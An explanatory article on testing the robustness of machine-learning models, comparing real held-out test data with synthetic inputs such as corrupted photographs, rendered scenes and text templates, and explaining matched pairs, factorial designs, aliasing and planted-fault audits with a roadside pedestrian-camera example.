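# Real-world held-out test data and synthetic test data for assessing AI robustness

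## What does it mean to claim that an AI system is robust, and what data can test the claim?

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from those its developers built it on. A model learns whatever patterns in its training examples help it answer correctly, and those patterns may not hold in another hospital or on another road. Developers can test for this with two main kinds of data. They can make synthetic inputs, changing one property at a time and tracking how the errors change. They can also collect a large, varied set of real inputs, keep it from everyone building the system, and count the system's errors on it at the end.

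Suppose a city mounts cameras on roadside poles, and a model reports whether there is a pedestrian in each picture. The developers trained the model on pictures taken on clear days by level cameras. Then fog comes in, or a lorry hits a pole and tilts its camera. Fog and tilt are factors, meaning properties of the input that can vary. They are also nuisance factors, because neither should change the correct answer, unless a camera tilts so far that the pedestrian is no longer in the picture.

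Whether the system is robust has no answer until someone says what it should be robust to. The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, usually performance in use. The modifier is the thing that changes, the domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much movement in the target is acceptable. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D, with tolerance α, if

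d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures how far the target has moved. The "do" marks an intervention: somebody sets the modifier to m, or could, and the definition concerns what would happen then. For the camera, the target might be the share of pedestrians missed, the modifier fog, the domain any fog that leaves 100 metres of visibility, and the tolerance two percentage points.

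However, a stable model can still perform badly. A 2023 survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, accepts that a model with very poor scores in both training and testing counts as robust because it is consistent. That definition is coherent, but such a model would have no practical use. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), a consensus guideline for medical AI, ties robustness to maintaining accuracy, which presupposes some accuracy to maintain. Most evaluations report only accuracy on the changed inputs, which *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises as lacking a theoretical basis. Accuracy alone can make a generally better model look more stable. A useful claim gives both the error rate under the original conditions and the change from it.

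### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission, defines each one. Training data is for fitting the model's learnable parameters, the numbers that the training algorithm adjusts. Validation data is for evaluating the trained system and tuning what training does not learn, such as the model's size or the speed at which it updates. Testing data is for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. The camera's developers might use validation pictures to decide how confident the model must be before it reports a pedestrian, and test pictures only to measure the finished system.

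The word "validation" can be misleading here. In machine learning it can refer to tuning a model, but in medical devices it means confirming that the finished device meets the requirements of its intended use. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft, April 2026) repeats a warning about these conflicting meanings.

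A held-out test set is one that developers use neither for training nor for any design decision. This is stricter than common practice. Freiesleben and Grote describe developers who train several candidate models and usually deploy the one with the lowest test error. Choosing a model is a design decision, so the test set is no longer held out, and the chosen model's score on it will tend to overstate its performance. A test set can also lose its held-out status when developers add altered copies of their examples before splitting the data at random, a practice Freiesleben and Grote also describe. A photograph could then end up in the training data and its mirror image in the test data. Splitting the original examples first avoids this.

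A test example can be too closely related to a training example even if it isn't a copy. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) asks developers to consider every source of dependence between training and test sets, including shared patients, sites and methods of data acquisition. The roadside camera films continuously, so a random split of the frames would put a pedestrian in the training data and the same pedestrian, a fraction of a second later, in the test data. The developers should hold out whole days, or whole crossings if they want to make claims about crossings the model has never seen.

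The reason for all this care is statistical. Following Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write f for the model, xᵢ for a test input, yᵢ for its correct answer and ℓ for the rule that scores an error. The test gives the empirical error, an average over n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

What anyone wants to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the inputs that the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify reading one as an estimate of the other:

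- The test data are independent of the model.
- The examples are independent draws from a single distribution.
- There are enough of them.

The number of test examples needed depends on the use. With 1,000 independent pictures and a true error rate of 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A thousand frames from a dozen video clips would leave far more uncertainty, because frames from the same clip are not independent. The conditions can be relaxed somewhat. For instance, some dependence between the model and the test data is tolerable if the error bounds are widened. But no test can directly confirm that the examples come from one distribution, so developers have to argue for it from how they collected the data.

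### Distribution shift

A data distribution describes how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was developed on and those it later receives. Test data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. A held-out score by itself measures performance only on data from the test set's source, so if that source contained only clear days, the score does not measure performance in fog.

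The distribution can be split into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) is how the answer depends on the input. In covariate shift (statisticians call the inputs "covariates"), P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. Fog is a standard example, because it makes grey pictures common without changing the rule for what counts as a pedestrian. In prior probability shift, the share of each answer changes, as when a school opens beside a crossing and pedestrians appear in more of the pictures. In concept shift, the correct answer for the same picture changes, as when the city decides that people on scooters now count as pedestrians.

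*Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) lists these varieties and adds that nobody can expect to find a model robust to all of them. A claim that a model is "robust to distribution shift" is therefore either empty or extremely ambitious unless it names the shift. Testing focuses mostly on covariate shift because, as long as the rule linking input to answer stays fixed, a tester can change the input and still score the model against the original answer.

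Robustness to deliberate attacks needs to be assessed separately. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs crafted to cause errors, from corruption robustness, which concerns differences between development and deployment data. An attacker chooses the input, so the frequency of an error in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often an attacker could cause it.

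### What counts as a synthetic input

A synthetic input is one that someone altered, rendered, generated with a model or wrote by following a script, rather than recorded as it occurred. These methods differ in what they let the tester control.

Altered real inputs are made by changing a recording. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses 38 corruptions of existing photographs, including noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and heavy JPEG compression. The camera's developers could do the same by adding digital fog to a clear picture. The street and the pedestrian stay the same, so the original label still applies. But the fog may be unrealistic. For example, a filter that greys the whole picture evenly doesn't reproduce the way real fog thickens with distance.

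Graphics software builds rendered scenes entirely from digital objects. Smutny and Jones (2025), in *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, wrote a script for the game engine Unreal that showed digital cats and dogs from 100 camera angles, against 10 backgrounds and under 8 lighting settings. They used the pictures only for training, but the same controls could also be used for testing. A tester could tilt a virtual roadside camera by exactly five degrees and see what comes into view at the edge, which no filter can recover from a photograph. The drawback is that everything in the scene, including any pedestrian, is digital rather than photographed.

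Model-generated inputs come from a system that has learned from data. An image generator can produce a picture of a pedestrian in fog, and a language model can play an impatient customer to test another language model. The request specifies only a few properties and the generator fills in the rest, so a foggy picture and a clear one may also differ in the street, the time of day and the pedestrian's coat. The test can also be hard to repeat. Smutny and Jones point out that generated images are not commonly reproducible unless the developer controls the model or its random seed.

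Testers of language systems usually use scripted or template text. A tester might write "Can I take this medicine if I am [age]?" and have a program fill in different ages, or script a whole conversation, including the turn at which the user loses patience. The tester controls all of the wording, but real users may not write that way.

Researchers and regulators define "synthetic" differently. Taori and colleagues apply it to modifications of existing images. Smutny and Jones reserve it for rendered images, and explicitly exclude the output of generative networks and flipped or blurred photographs. In its 2026 draft, IMDRF separates augmentation, such as rotating an X-ray or changing its brightness, from "synthetic or simulated" data that supplements data from humans. A clear photograph with digital fog added is therefore synthetic to Taori and colleagues, not synthetic to Smutny and Jones,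 and augmented to IMDRF. Studies that share the label may have used different kinds of data, so the label alone is not a sound basis for comparing them. The definition at the start of this discussion follows the broader usage and covers all four methods.

A test set of real images can still be unrepresentative of ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues count a dataset as natural if its images are unmodified, so their natural datasets include ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that one particular model misclassified.

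Augmentation, the making of altered copies of real examples, can be used for both training and testing. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing robustness, which means examining a fixed model, from improving it, which means changing how developers build the next model. A fog filter can be used for either purpose. Smutny and Jones flipped, zoomed and rotated only their training images and left their real validation and test images unaltered.

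### What a claim of robustness asserts

Suppose the supplier of the roadside cameras claims that the system is robust to fog. This claim could mean several things, and testing each one requires different data.

A robustness claim can be a sensitivity claim, which is a claim about how much the error rate changes when a given factor changes. For example, the claim might be that going from clear air to fog with 100 metres of visibility raises the share of missed pedestrians by no more than two percentage points. Testing this requires a comparison in which only the fog changes.

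A population claim gives a system's error rate over the inputs it receives in a specified setting, such as all of a city's crossings over a winter. Testing the claim requires a held-out sample from that setting, with fog, rain, darkness and crowds about as common as they are there.

The supplier might also be making a rare-failure claim, meaning that a given failure happens less often than a stated rate. An example is the claim that the system overlooks a pedestrian in plain view less than once in a million encounters. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about three million independent encounters with no such failure.

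None of these claims can substitute for another. Measuring precisely how fog affects the system doesn't show how often fog occurs. A system can also have a low average error rate and still fail completely in fog. If 1% of the pictures are foggy and the system gets all of those wrong, its overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point.

Researchers in many fields discuss such gaps under the names internal and external validity. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), a paper on tests of language models, defines internal validity as the extent to which an outcome is attributable to the factor under study, free of confounding. Two factors are confounded when they vary together, so that their effects can't be told apart. Perhaps most of the city's foggy pictures come from a riverside crossing where the pole also leans. The extra errors there could come from the fog or from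 the tilt, and more pictures from the same crossing would not show which. Adding digital fog to pictures from level cameras would separate the two effects. Sensitivity claims depend above all on internal validity.

External validity is whether a result holds elsewhere, and both population claims and rare-failure claims depend on it. Digital fog may be a poor guide to real fog, even when the comparison isolates its effect cleanly. The guideline *FUTURE-AI* has developers start by listing the sources of variation a tool may meet, such as different equipment or a technical fault. A synthetic test can vary only the listed factors. Real data can also contain factors nobody thought of, but they come from particular settings, so external validity is a concern for them too. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that deciding which outside phenomena a test should match is a value judgement, as when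 someone decides whose streets a test of the cameras should represent.

Usage of these terms varies somewhat. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses internal validity to mean the reliability of the measurement, which suffers when a test has too few examples or wrong labels. These defects are different from confounding. Even with a large test and perfect labels, an evaluator can still attribute errors caused by the fog to the tilt.

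Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure for matching claims to data from the theory of psychological testing. The tester states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish between generalization, which extends a result from the test examples to the source they came from, and extrapolation, which extends it further to other data and related tasks. A supplier with held-out pictures from one winter in one city might generalize from them quite safely. Extrapolating to a second city, with different weather and camera mounts, would need separate evidence, and until the supplier has it, the claim should name the first city.

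## How do synthetic inputs show which factor makes a system fail?

The roadside camera's recorded foggy and clear pictures can differ in other ways, such as a leaning pole, so comparing the model's errors on them may not show whether fog is the cause. A tester can instead add fog to a copy of a clear picture and run the model on both. This matched pair differs only in the fog, so if the model finds the pedestrian in one picture and misses her in the other, the added fog is the reason.

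Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, describe this as using synthetic data as a probe, and note that researchers do it far less often than they train on synthetic data. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network* (2025) explains the reasoning with a causal diagram. An artificially corrupted picture depends only on the clean picture, the type of corruption and its severity. The tester chooses the type and severity and uses the same clean pictures throughout, so no confounder can affect the comparison.

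Matched pairs also make the estimate more precise. Say the tester has 1,000 pairs, and the model gets 40 of the clear pictures and 100 of the foggy ones wrong. Let b be the number of pairs where fog turns a right answer into a wrong one, and c the number where it does the reverse. If b = 65 and c = 5, then

change in error = (b − c)/n = (65 − 5)/1,000 = 6 percentage points,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

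Two unrelated samples of 1,000 pictures with the same error rates would give a standard error of about 1.1 points. Pairing helps because most of what makes a picture hard is the same in both copies and cancels out. The pairs still need to be independent of one another.

The count c can be above zero because corruption can turn a wrong answer right. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, found that corruption moved some originally wrong answers towards the right one, and that this happened more as the corruption got worse. The paper attributes this to unstable predictions, since the damage to originally right answers was larger and also grew. A tester should therefore report b and c separately, because a net change of zero could mean either that fog has no effect or that it turns as many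 right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

### Varying several factors together

Now suppose the tester makes four versions of every picture, with and without fog and with and without a tilted camera, and gets these invented error rates:

| | Level camera | Tilted camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 4% | 6% |
| Fog | 10% | 30% |

A tester who changed one factor at a time would never test the combination of fog and tilt in the bottom right cell. Fog alone adds 6 points and tilt alone adds 2, so the tester would probably expect 4 + 6 + 2 = 12% for the two together, when the real figure is 30%.

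A design that tests every combination is called a full factorial. The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over all levels of the other factors, which is also how *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical trials, uses the term. For fog, the tester averages the increase with a level camera and the increase with a tilted one:

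main effect of fog = [(10 − 4) + (30 − 6)]/2 = (6 + 24)/2 = 15 points.

For tilt, the average is over clear and foggy air:

main effect of tilt = [(6 − 4) + (30 − 10)]/2 = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 points.

The interaction measures how far the effect of one factor depends on the other:

interaction = [(30 − 6) − (10 − 4)]/2 = (24 − 6)/2 = 9 points.

Starting from tilt gives the same answer, (20 − 2)/2 = 9. Some authors don't halve the difference and would report 18, so it's worth checking which convention a paper uses.

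The 15-point main effect of fog is the average of a 6-point loss for level cameras and a 24-point loss for tilted ones. The two losses get equal weight because the tester made equal numbers of each. If one pole in a hundred leans, the average loss from fog across the city is 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 24, or about 6.2 points. The synthetic test can measure the two losses, but someone has to count the leaning poles in the city to know how to weight them.

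Interactions can be much larger than main effects. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave a question-answering model short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. They varied the profession and whether the man or the woman held it, and the model failed at these rates:

| Profession | The woman is the right answer | The man is the right answer |
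| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| Secretary | 4.0% | 60.5% |

By the same arithmetic, the main effect of the right answer being a woman is [(89.1 − 3.2) + (4.0 − 60.5)]/2, or 14.7 points. The main effect of profession is about 14 points, and the interaction is 71. The model mostly assigns jobs by stereotype, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that it is somewhat worse at questions about women.

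### Testing only some of the combinations

Ten factors at two levels each have 1,024 possible combinations, and k factors have 2ᵏ. A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen subset of these, but some effects then become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing.

In the camera example, suppose the tester adds a third factor, darkness, but can test only four of the eight combinations. A standard choice is to make the picture dark when fog and tilt are both present or both absent, and light otherwise. Suppose also that darkness has no effect on this model. The four error rates are 4% (clear, level, dark), 10% (fog, level, light), 6% (clear, tilted, light) and 30% (fog, tilted, dark). The tester calculates the effect of darkness as (4 + 30)/2 − (10 + 6)/2 = 9 percentage points. This difference comes from the interaction between fog and tilt, but the tester has wrongly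 attributed it to darkness.

In general, when a design keeps one combination in every 2ᵖ, each effect it can estimate is mixed, or confounded, with 2ᵖ − 1 others (*The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, 2026). The usual justification is that the others are interactions small enough to ignore. Statisticians grade designs by resolution, which determines which interactions a design may confound (*Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, 2025). At resolution III, main effects are mixed with two-factor interactions, as in the example above. At resolution IV, main effects are not mixed with two-factor interactions, but those interactions are mixed with one another. At resolution V, main effects and two-factor interactions are all separate from one another. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used a resolution V design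 to study five choices in training small language models. It tested 16 of the 32 possible combinations and still had to assume that interactions among three or more choices were small.

Fractional designs make most sense when each run takes a lot of computation, such as training a model. Running a trained classifier on another altered picture takes very little, so a tester with only a handful of factors has little reason to accept aliasing. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) ran the full design on language models. The study used the same tasks throughout and tested all 32 combinations of two settings of the system prompt, which holds standing instructions to the model, and the presence or absence of four manipulative styles, such as personal derogation and denial of reality.

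### Graded corruptions of photographs

ImageNet-C is the best-known test built from altered photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and programmed 15 corruptions to apply to them, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so there are 75 altered versions of each picture.

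Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scaled the errors against those of AlexNet, an early neural network. Write Eₛ(f, c) for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ Eₛ(f, c) / Σₛ Eₛ(AlexNet, c), with s running from 1 to 5,

usually written as a percentage. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

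A model can get a good mCE just by being more accurate overall. Suppose AlexNet's average error rises from 45% on clean pictures to 65% in fog, and a newer model's rises from 20% to 40%. The newer model's corruption error is 40/65, or 62%, although fog adds 20 points to both models' error. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error first. In this example it is 20/20, or 100%. When they applied both measures to the networks of the time, the mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, while the relative measure hardly improved.

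The score for each corruption is more useful for diagnosis than the average, the mCE. ResNet-50 scored 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted-glass blur, so it had improved on AlexNet far more on brightness. The mCE doesn't show this difference. It also doesn't estimate the error rate in any particular place, because it gives frost and JPEG compression equal weight, however rare frost is there. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) reviews evidence that a model's robustness to one kind of noise correlates with its robustness to others. Seven of the 15 corruptions are noise or blur, so the mCE probably counts related weaknesses several times.

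ImageNet-C also applies one corruption at a time, so its 75 conditions include no interactions between corruptions. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) combined six simple corruptions into 160 composite conditions, counting different orders of the same corruptions as separate conditions. *TESTNAV* (2026) criticizes ImageNet-C and similar tests for text and computer code for omitting combinations, and searches for revealing ones within a fixed budget. Such a search is good for finding failures, but it tests some combinations more than others, so it doesn't by itself give the balanced comparison needed to say how much each factor contributed.

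### Rendered scenes

A tester needs a rendered scene to turn an object round or move it to another room. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) released software for testing models on such scenes. The user supplies digital objects and backgrounds and chooses "controls", such as rotation, zoom or lighting. The program renders combinations of these, runs the model on each picture and records the result. They found that ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet, was generally very accurate on an orange at twofold zoom but failed at the same zoom in front of one sunlit mountain scene. Varying zoom and background separately would have missed this failure.

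Leclerc and colleagues used synthetic images to test a guess about why a classifier failed on a coffee mug. The classifier did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually have coffee in them, so they guessed that the classifier was partly recognising the coffee. They wrote a new control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and kept the viewpoint fixed while they changed the liquid. The prediction stayed the same for every liquid at only 20.7% of viewpoints. With more water the classifier tended towards "bucket", and with more milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle". This would be very hard to establish from photographs alone, because photographs of mugs of milk and mugs of coffee also tend to differ in the mug, the table and the time of day.

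*PUG* (2023), a family of datasets that Meta made with a game engine, contains both kinds of design. PUG: Animals is a full factorial of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 pictures. If a model recognises the elephant on a road but fails on the same elephant in a museum, the background is responsible. PUG: ImageNet has more factors but varies them one at a time, so it needs 122 pictures per object. Rendering every combination would take about nine million pictures per object, or 6.6 billion in total. A single graphics processor would need about 210 years to do this at the paper's speed of roughly one picture a second.

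PUG: ImageNet, which varies one factor at a time, showed that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to robustness to the rendered factors, at least among the models of 2023. Across all the models tested, *PUG* found no significant relationship between the two. One vision transformer scored 84.3% on ImageNet against 83.6% for a rival called Swin, but when the camera turned sideways it scored 37.5% against Swin's 56.0%. PUG: ImageNet can't show whether a model that copes with dim light and with an odd angle copes with both together.

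### Templates for text

For language, testers can use templates. In CheckList, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, a template might read "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", with a list of words for each slot. Using every combination gives a full factorial in words. The tester organises the tests by capability, such as handling negation or names, and chooses among three types:

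- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. "The food is not poor" shouldn't count as negative.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks that the prediction stays the same, for example when a complaint about an airline mentions a different city.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive.

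Invariance and directional tests use matched pairs of sentences. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either sentence, so the tests are easy to build from any unlabelled text. But a model that gives the same wrong answer to both sentences passes an invariance test, so the tester also needs some labelled examples.

In 2019, changing a place name altered the output of Google's commercial sentiment model in 20.8% of cases, and the model failed in 54.2% of cases with phrases such as "not poor". Two research models failed simple negation tests, although they got 91.5% and 93.9% right on the validation sentences containing a negation in their usual dataset. All these models are long obsolete, but the reason for the mismatch probably still applies. A sentence with "not" in it usually contains other clues to its sentiment, which are missing from test sentences built from a template.

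Later work suggests that these sensitivities don't carry over well from one task to another. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared categories of prompt wording across several language models and datasets. The category had a significant effect for every pairing of model and dataset, but the effect varied with both. A claim that a model is sensitive to wording is therefore incomplete without the task and the kind of rewording.

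### An audit with faults planted in advance

Nobody knows for certain what causes the problems that all of these tests find. To check whether the method identifies the right cause, one can build a model with a known fault and see whether the test finds it. Sarkar (2026) did this in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, using designs and statistics from the theory of experiments. Sarkar knew of no earlier use of that theory in generating synthetic data for vision. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) credits the broader idea of using the theory to test robustness to a 2023 proposal, but agrees that AI researchers seldom use it.

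The main experiment used dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in size, orientation and position. The model had to say whether each shape was a square, an ellipse or a heart. Sarkar deliberately built two faults into the 30,000 training pictures. First, squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, so the model could use position as a shortcut. Second, only 5 of the 40 possible orientations appeared, which left a gap in coverage. The model got every training picture right but only 49.9% of a balanced test set.

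To find the causes, Sarkar used one-way analysis of variance on the model's loss, a number for each picture that is higher when the prediction is worse. For each factor, the analyst groups the pictures by level and calculates

F = (variation between the group averages) / (variation within the groups),

with each part divided by its degrees of freedom. If a factor makes no difference, F should be close to 1. The table gives Sarkar's F values. The share of the variation in loss that each factor accounts for follows approximately from F, the number of levels G and the N = 5,000 pictures, as F(G − 1)/[F(G − 1) + N − G].

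| Factor | Levels | Planted fault | F | Share of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 3 | (the answer itself) | 219.7 | 8% |
| Orientation | 40 | 35 levels missing from training | 45.9 | 27% |
| Size | 6 | none | 5.8 | 0.6% |
| Horizontal position | 32 | tied to shape | 2.1 | 1.3% |
| Vertical position | 32 | none | 1.5 | 0.9% |

Both planted faults were statistically significant, and Sarkar counts this as a correct diagnosis. The evidence is strong for orientation, since the model also did much worse on the orientations missing from training. The evidence is weak for the position shortcut, since horizontal position explains hardly more than vertical position, which was also significant but had no planted fault. Size was also significant. Under the paper's rule, an irrelevant factor with a significant effect counts as a shortcut unless it is a coverage gap, yet the results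 list no fault for vertical position or size.

The one-way analysis probably caused the weak result. A model that looks only at position would get squares right only on the left and hearts right only on the right. In a balanced test set, a third of the shapes in each region match the shortcut, so the error rate is 67% on the left, in the middle and on the right. Averaged over shapes, position appears to make no difference, even though it is the only thing the model uses. The shortcut is an interaction between shape and position, much like the one between sex and profession in the doctor and secretary test. Sarkar acknowledges that settings with strong interactions may need a multi-way analysis, and on this reading the paper's first planted shortcut was already such a setting.

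The experiment also provides little evidence on whether a small design is enough. Sarkar proposes an 8-run fractional factorial for five factors and labels it resolution IV. It sets the fourth factor to the product of the first two and the fifth to the product of the first and third, the same arrangement that caused the effect of fog and tilt to be attributed to darkness. That makes it resolution III, and a two-level design of resolution IV for five factors needs 16 runs. Sarkar ran the published audit on 5,000 balanced pictures instead of using the 8-run design. This avoids the aliasing but gives up the efficiency of a small design.

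Repairing the model with data aimed at the diagnosed faults raised its accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. The same number of pictures drawn at random from all combinations of factors raised it to 82.4%, and another random scheme raised it to 85.1%. Sarkar presents the random schemes as reference points because they draw on the full balanced dataset, but anyone with a generator that controls every factor could sample in the same way. The diagnosis may still be useful because it explains why the model failed, but this experiment doesn't show that it leads to a better repair. In a second experiment, on outlining objects in simple generated scenes, random sampling also did very slightly better. These are toy pictures, and it is unknown whether the approach would do better with dozens of factors and realistic scenes.

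### When the comparison breaks down

The first requirement is that altering the input doesn't change the correct answer. If digital fog is dense enough to hide the pedestrian completely, the model's failure to detect her reflects only the tester's choice of fog. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often obscures the object. *Know What You do not Know* (2025), which tests how well models report their own uncertainty, excludes zoom blur and motion blur because they may change what a picture means. In text, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in a question about population changes the answer. Testers can check for this by having people label a sample of the altered inputs without seeing the originals. If they can't find the pedestrian either, the tester should drop that severity or report it separately.

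Realism is harder to check. In Leclerc and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18 recognised a rendered bowl against a plain white background only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84.0% for bowls in ImageNet. For the baseball, the figures were 100% when rendered and 66.0% in ImageNet. Rendering therefore raised the error rate for one object and lowered it for the other. A comparison between rendered pictures with and without fog can still be valid if rendering adds the same number of errors to both, because subtracting one error count from the other removes them. But if digital fog is especially confusing on digital surfaces, rendering and fog interact, and the estimated effect of fog is wrong for real streets. When the team rebuilt some scenes in a real room, the classifier's success or failure matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases, with less agreement for metallic objects such as the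 hammer and drill.

Full factorial designs add another realism problem because they include every combination of factors, even those that don't occur in the real world. For example, *PUG* includes a grass-textured penguin in a restaurant. Such images help separate the effects of texture and shape, but a large main effect that comes mostly from impossible combinations is not a reason to delay a product.

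A synthetic test also misses any factor that nobody listed, such as a spider's web across the lens, however many pictures the tester adds. Sarkar concedes this about the audit, and Hofmeijer and colleagues think some real-world variation may be impossible to anticipate. Testers can also group the factors in different ways. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) objects that existing benchmarks typically group corruptions for convenience, when they could group them by the stages of image formation, from the air to the lens to the sensor. Grouping by stage would be more practical for the camera's owner, because lens faults and weather problems call for different fixes.

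Finally, the generator may change something besides the factor the tester asked it to change. Hendrycks and Dietterich note a small example in ImageNet-C, where pictures with added noise also have slight compression damage because they are saved as JPEGs. Image generators can make larger unrequested changes because they fill in whatever the request leaves open, and *PUG* warns that they sometimes ignore part of the request.

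Sarkar tested the audit on a deliberately faulty generator that drew coloured shapes in three styles. The "rough" style also made shapes 30% larger, and the "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. Compared with a correct generator, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6, which Sarkar reads as detecting the leak. But F for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, although the fault didn't involve shape, so someone who didn't already know the answer might have suspected the wrong pair of factors. The comparison also needs a correct generator, and anyone who had one would use it for the test. Measuring the pictures directly is simpler. Counting the pixels in each shape would have shown that the rough ones were too big before any model was tested on them. Similarly, a tester who adds fog with an image generator can check that the pedestrian is still there and the same size.

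## What does a synthetic test show when similar alterations were used in training?

Suppose the supplier of the roadside cameras adds digital fog to half of its training pictures, then tests the model on new pictures with the same digital fog. Comparing the model's results on each foggy test picture and its clear original still correctly measures how much this fog harms the model. If the harm is small, the model has learned to deal with this fog. That is useful to know in a foggy city, and training for a known problem is reasonable. But the result is poor evidence that the model would cope with smoke or a scratched lens, which were not in its training pictures.

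### Training on one kind of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested whether training a network on one image distortion helps it handle another. They trained networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They trained nine of these networks on a single version of the pictures each, such as ordinary colour, low contrast or one of two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

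The networks consistently beat people on distortions from their training, although people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. This skill hardly transferred to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two look much alike to people.

More varied training didn't solve the problem. Two more networks were each trained on every version except one of the two kinds of noise. They did well on everything they had been trained on but got only about 11–14% right on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise got more than 70%. A tester who knew only the scores might have concluded that the network trained on the noise was far more robust, when the main difference was the training data.

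Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion improved on a few distortions they hadn't seen. But they also trained for twice as long, which Geirhos and colleagues think may explain most of the improvement. All these networks are obsolete, so the 11–14% figure can't be used to judge current models. Leaving one distortion out of training and then testing on it is still a good design.

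### Alterations that merely resemble the test

Researchers who tested on ImageNet-C usually kept its exact 15 corruptions out of their training augmentations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this isn't enough, because other augmentations can produce similar images. They trained models on small labelled pictures with various augmentations other than motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Colour changes in training didn't help, but geometric changes such as shifts helped a lot. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and slightly shifted copies look like blur when overlaid.

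To measure this kind of similarity, they used a trained network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the answer. The effect of a transformation t is the average change it makes to the features f̂ over a sample of pictures x:

f(t) = average of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

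where a runs over 100,000 transformations drawn from the scheme and c over 100 random instances of the corruption. It is the distance to the closest transformation the scheme produced, because a few close examples can be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

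They then trained a model on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic transformations. Models trained on transformations closer to a corruption generally had lower error on it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but brightness was an exception.

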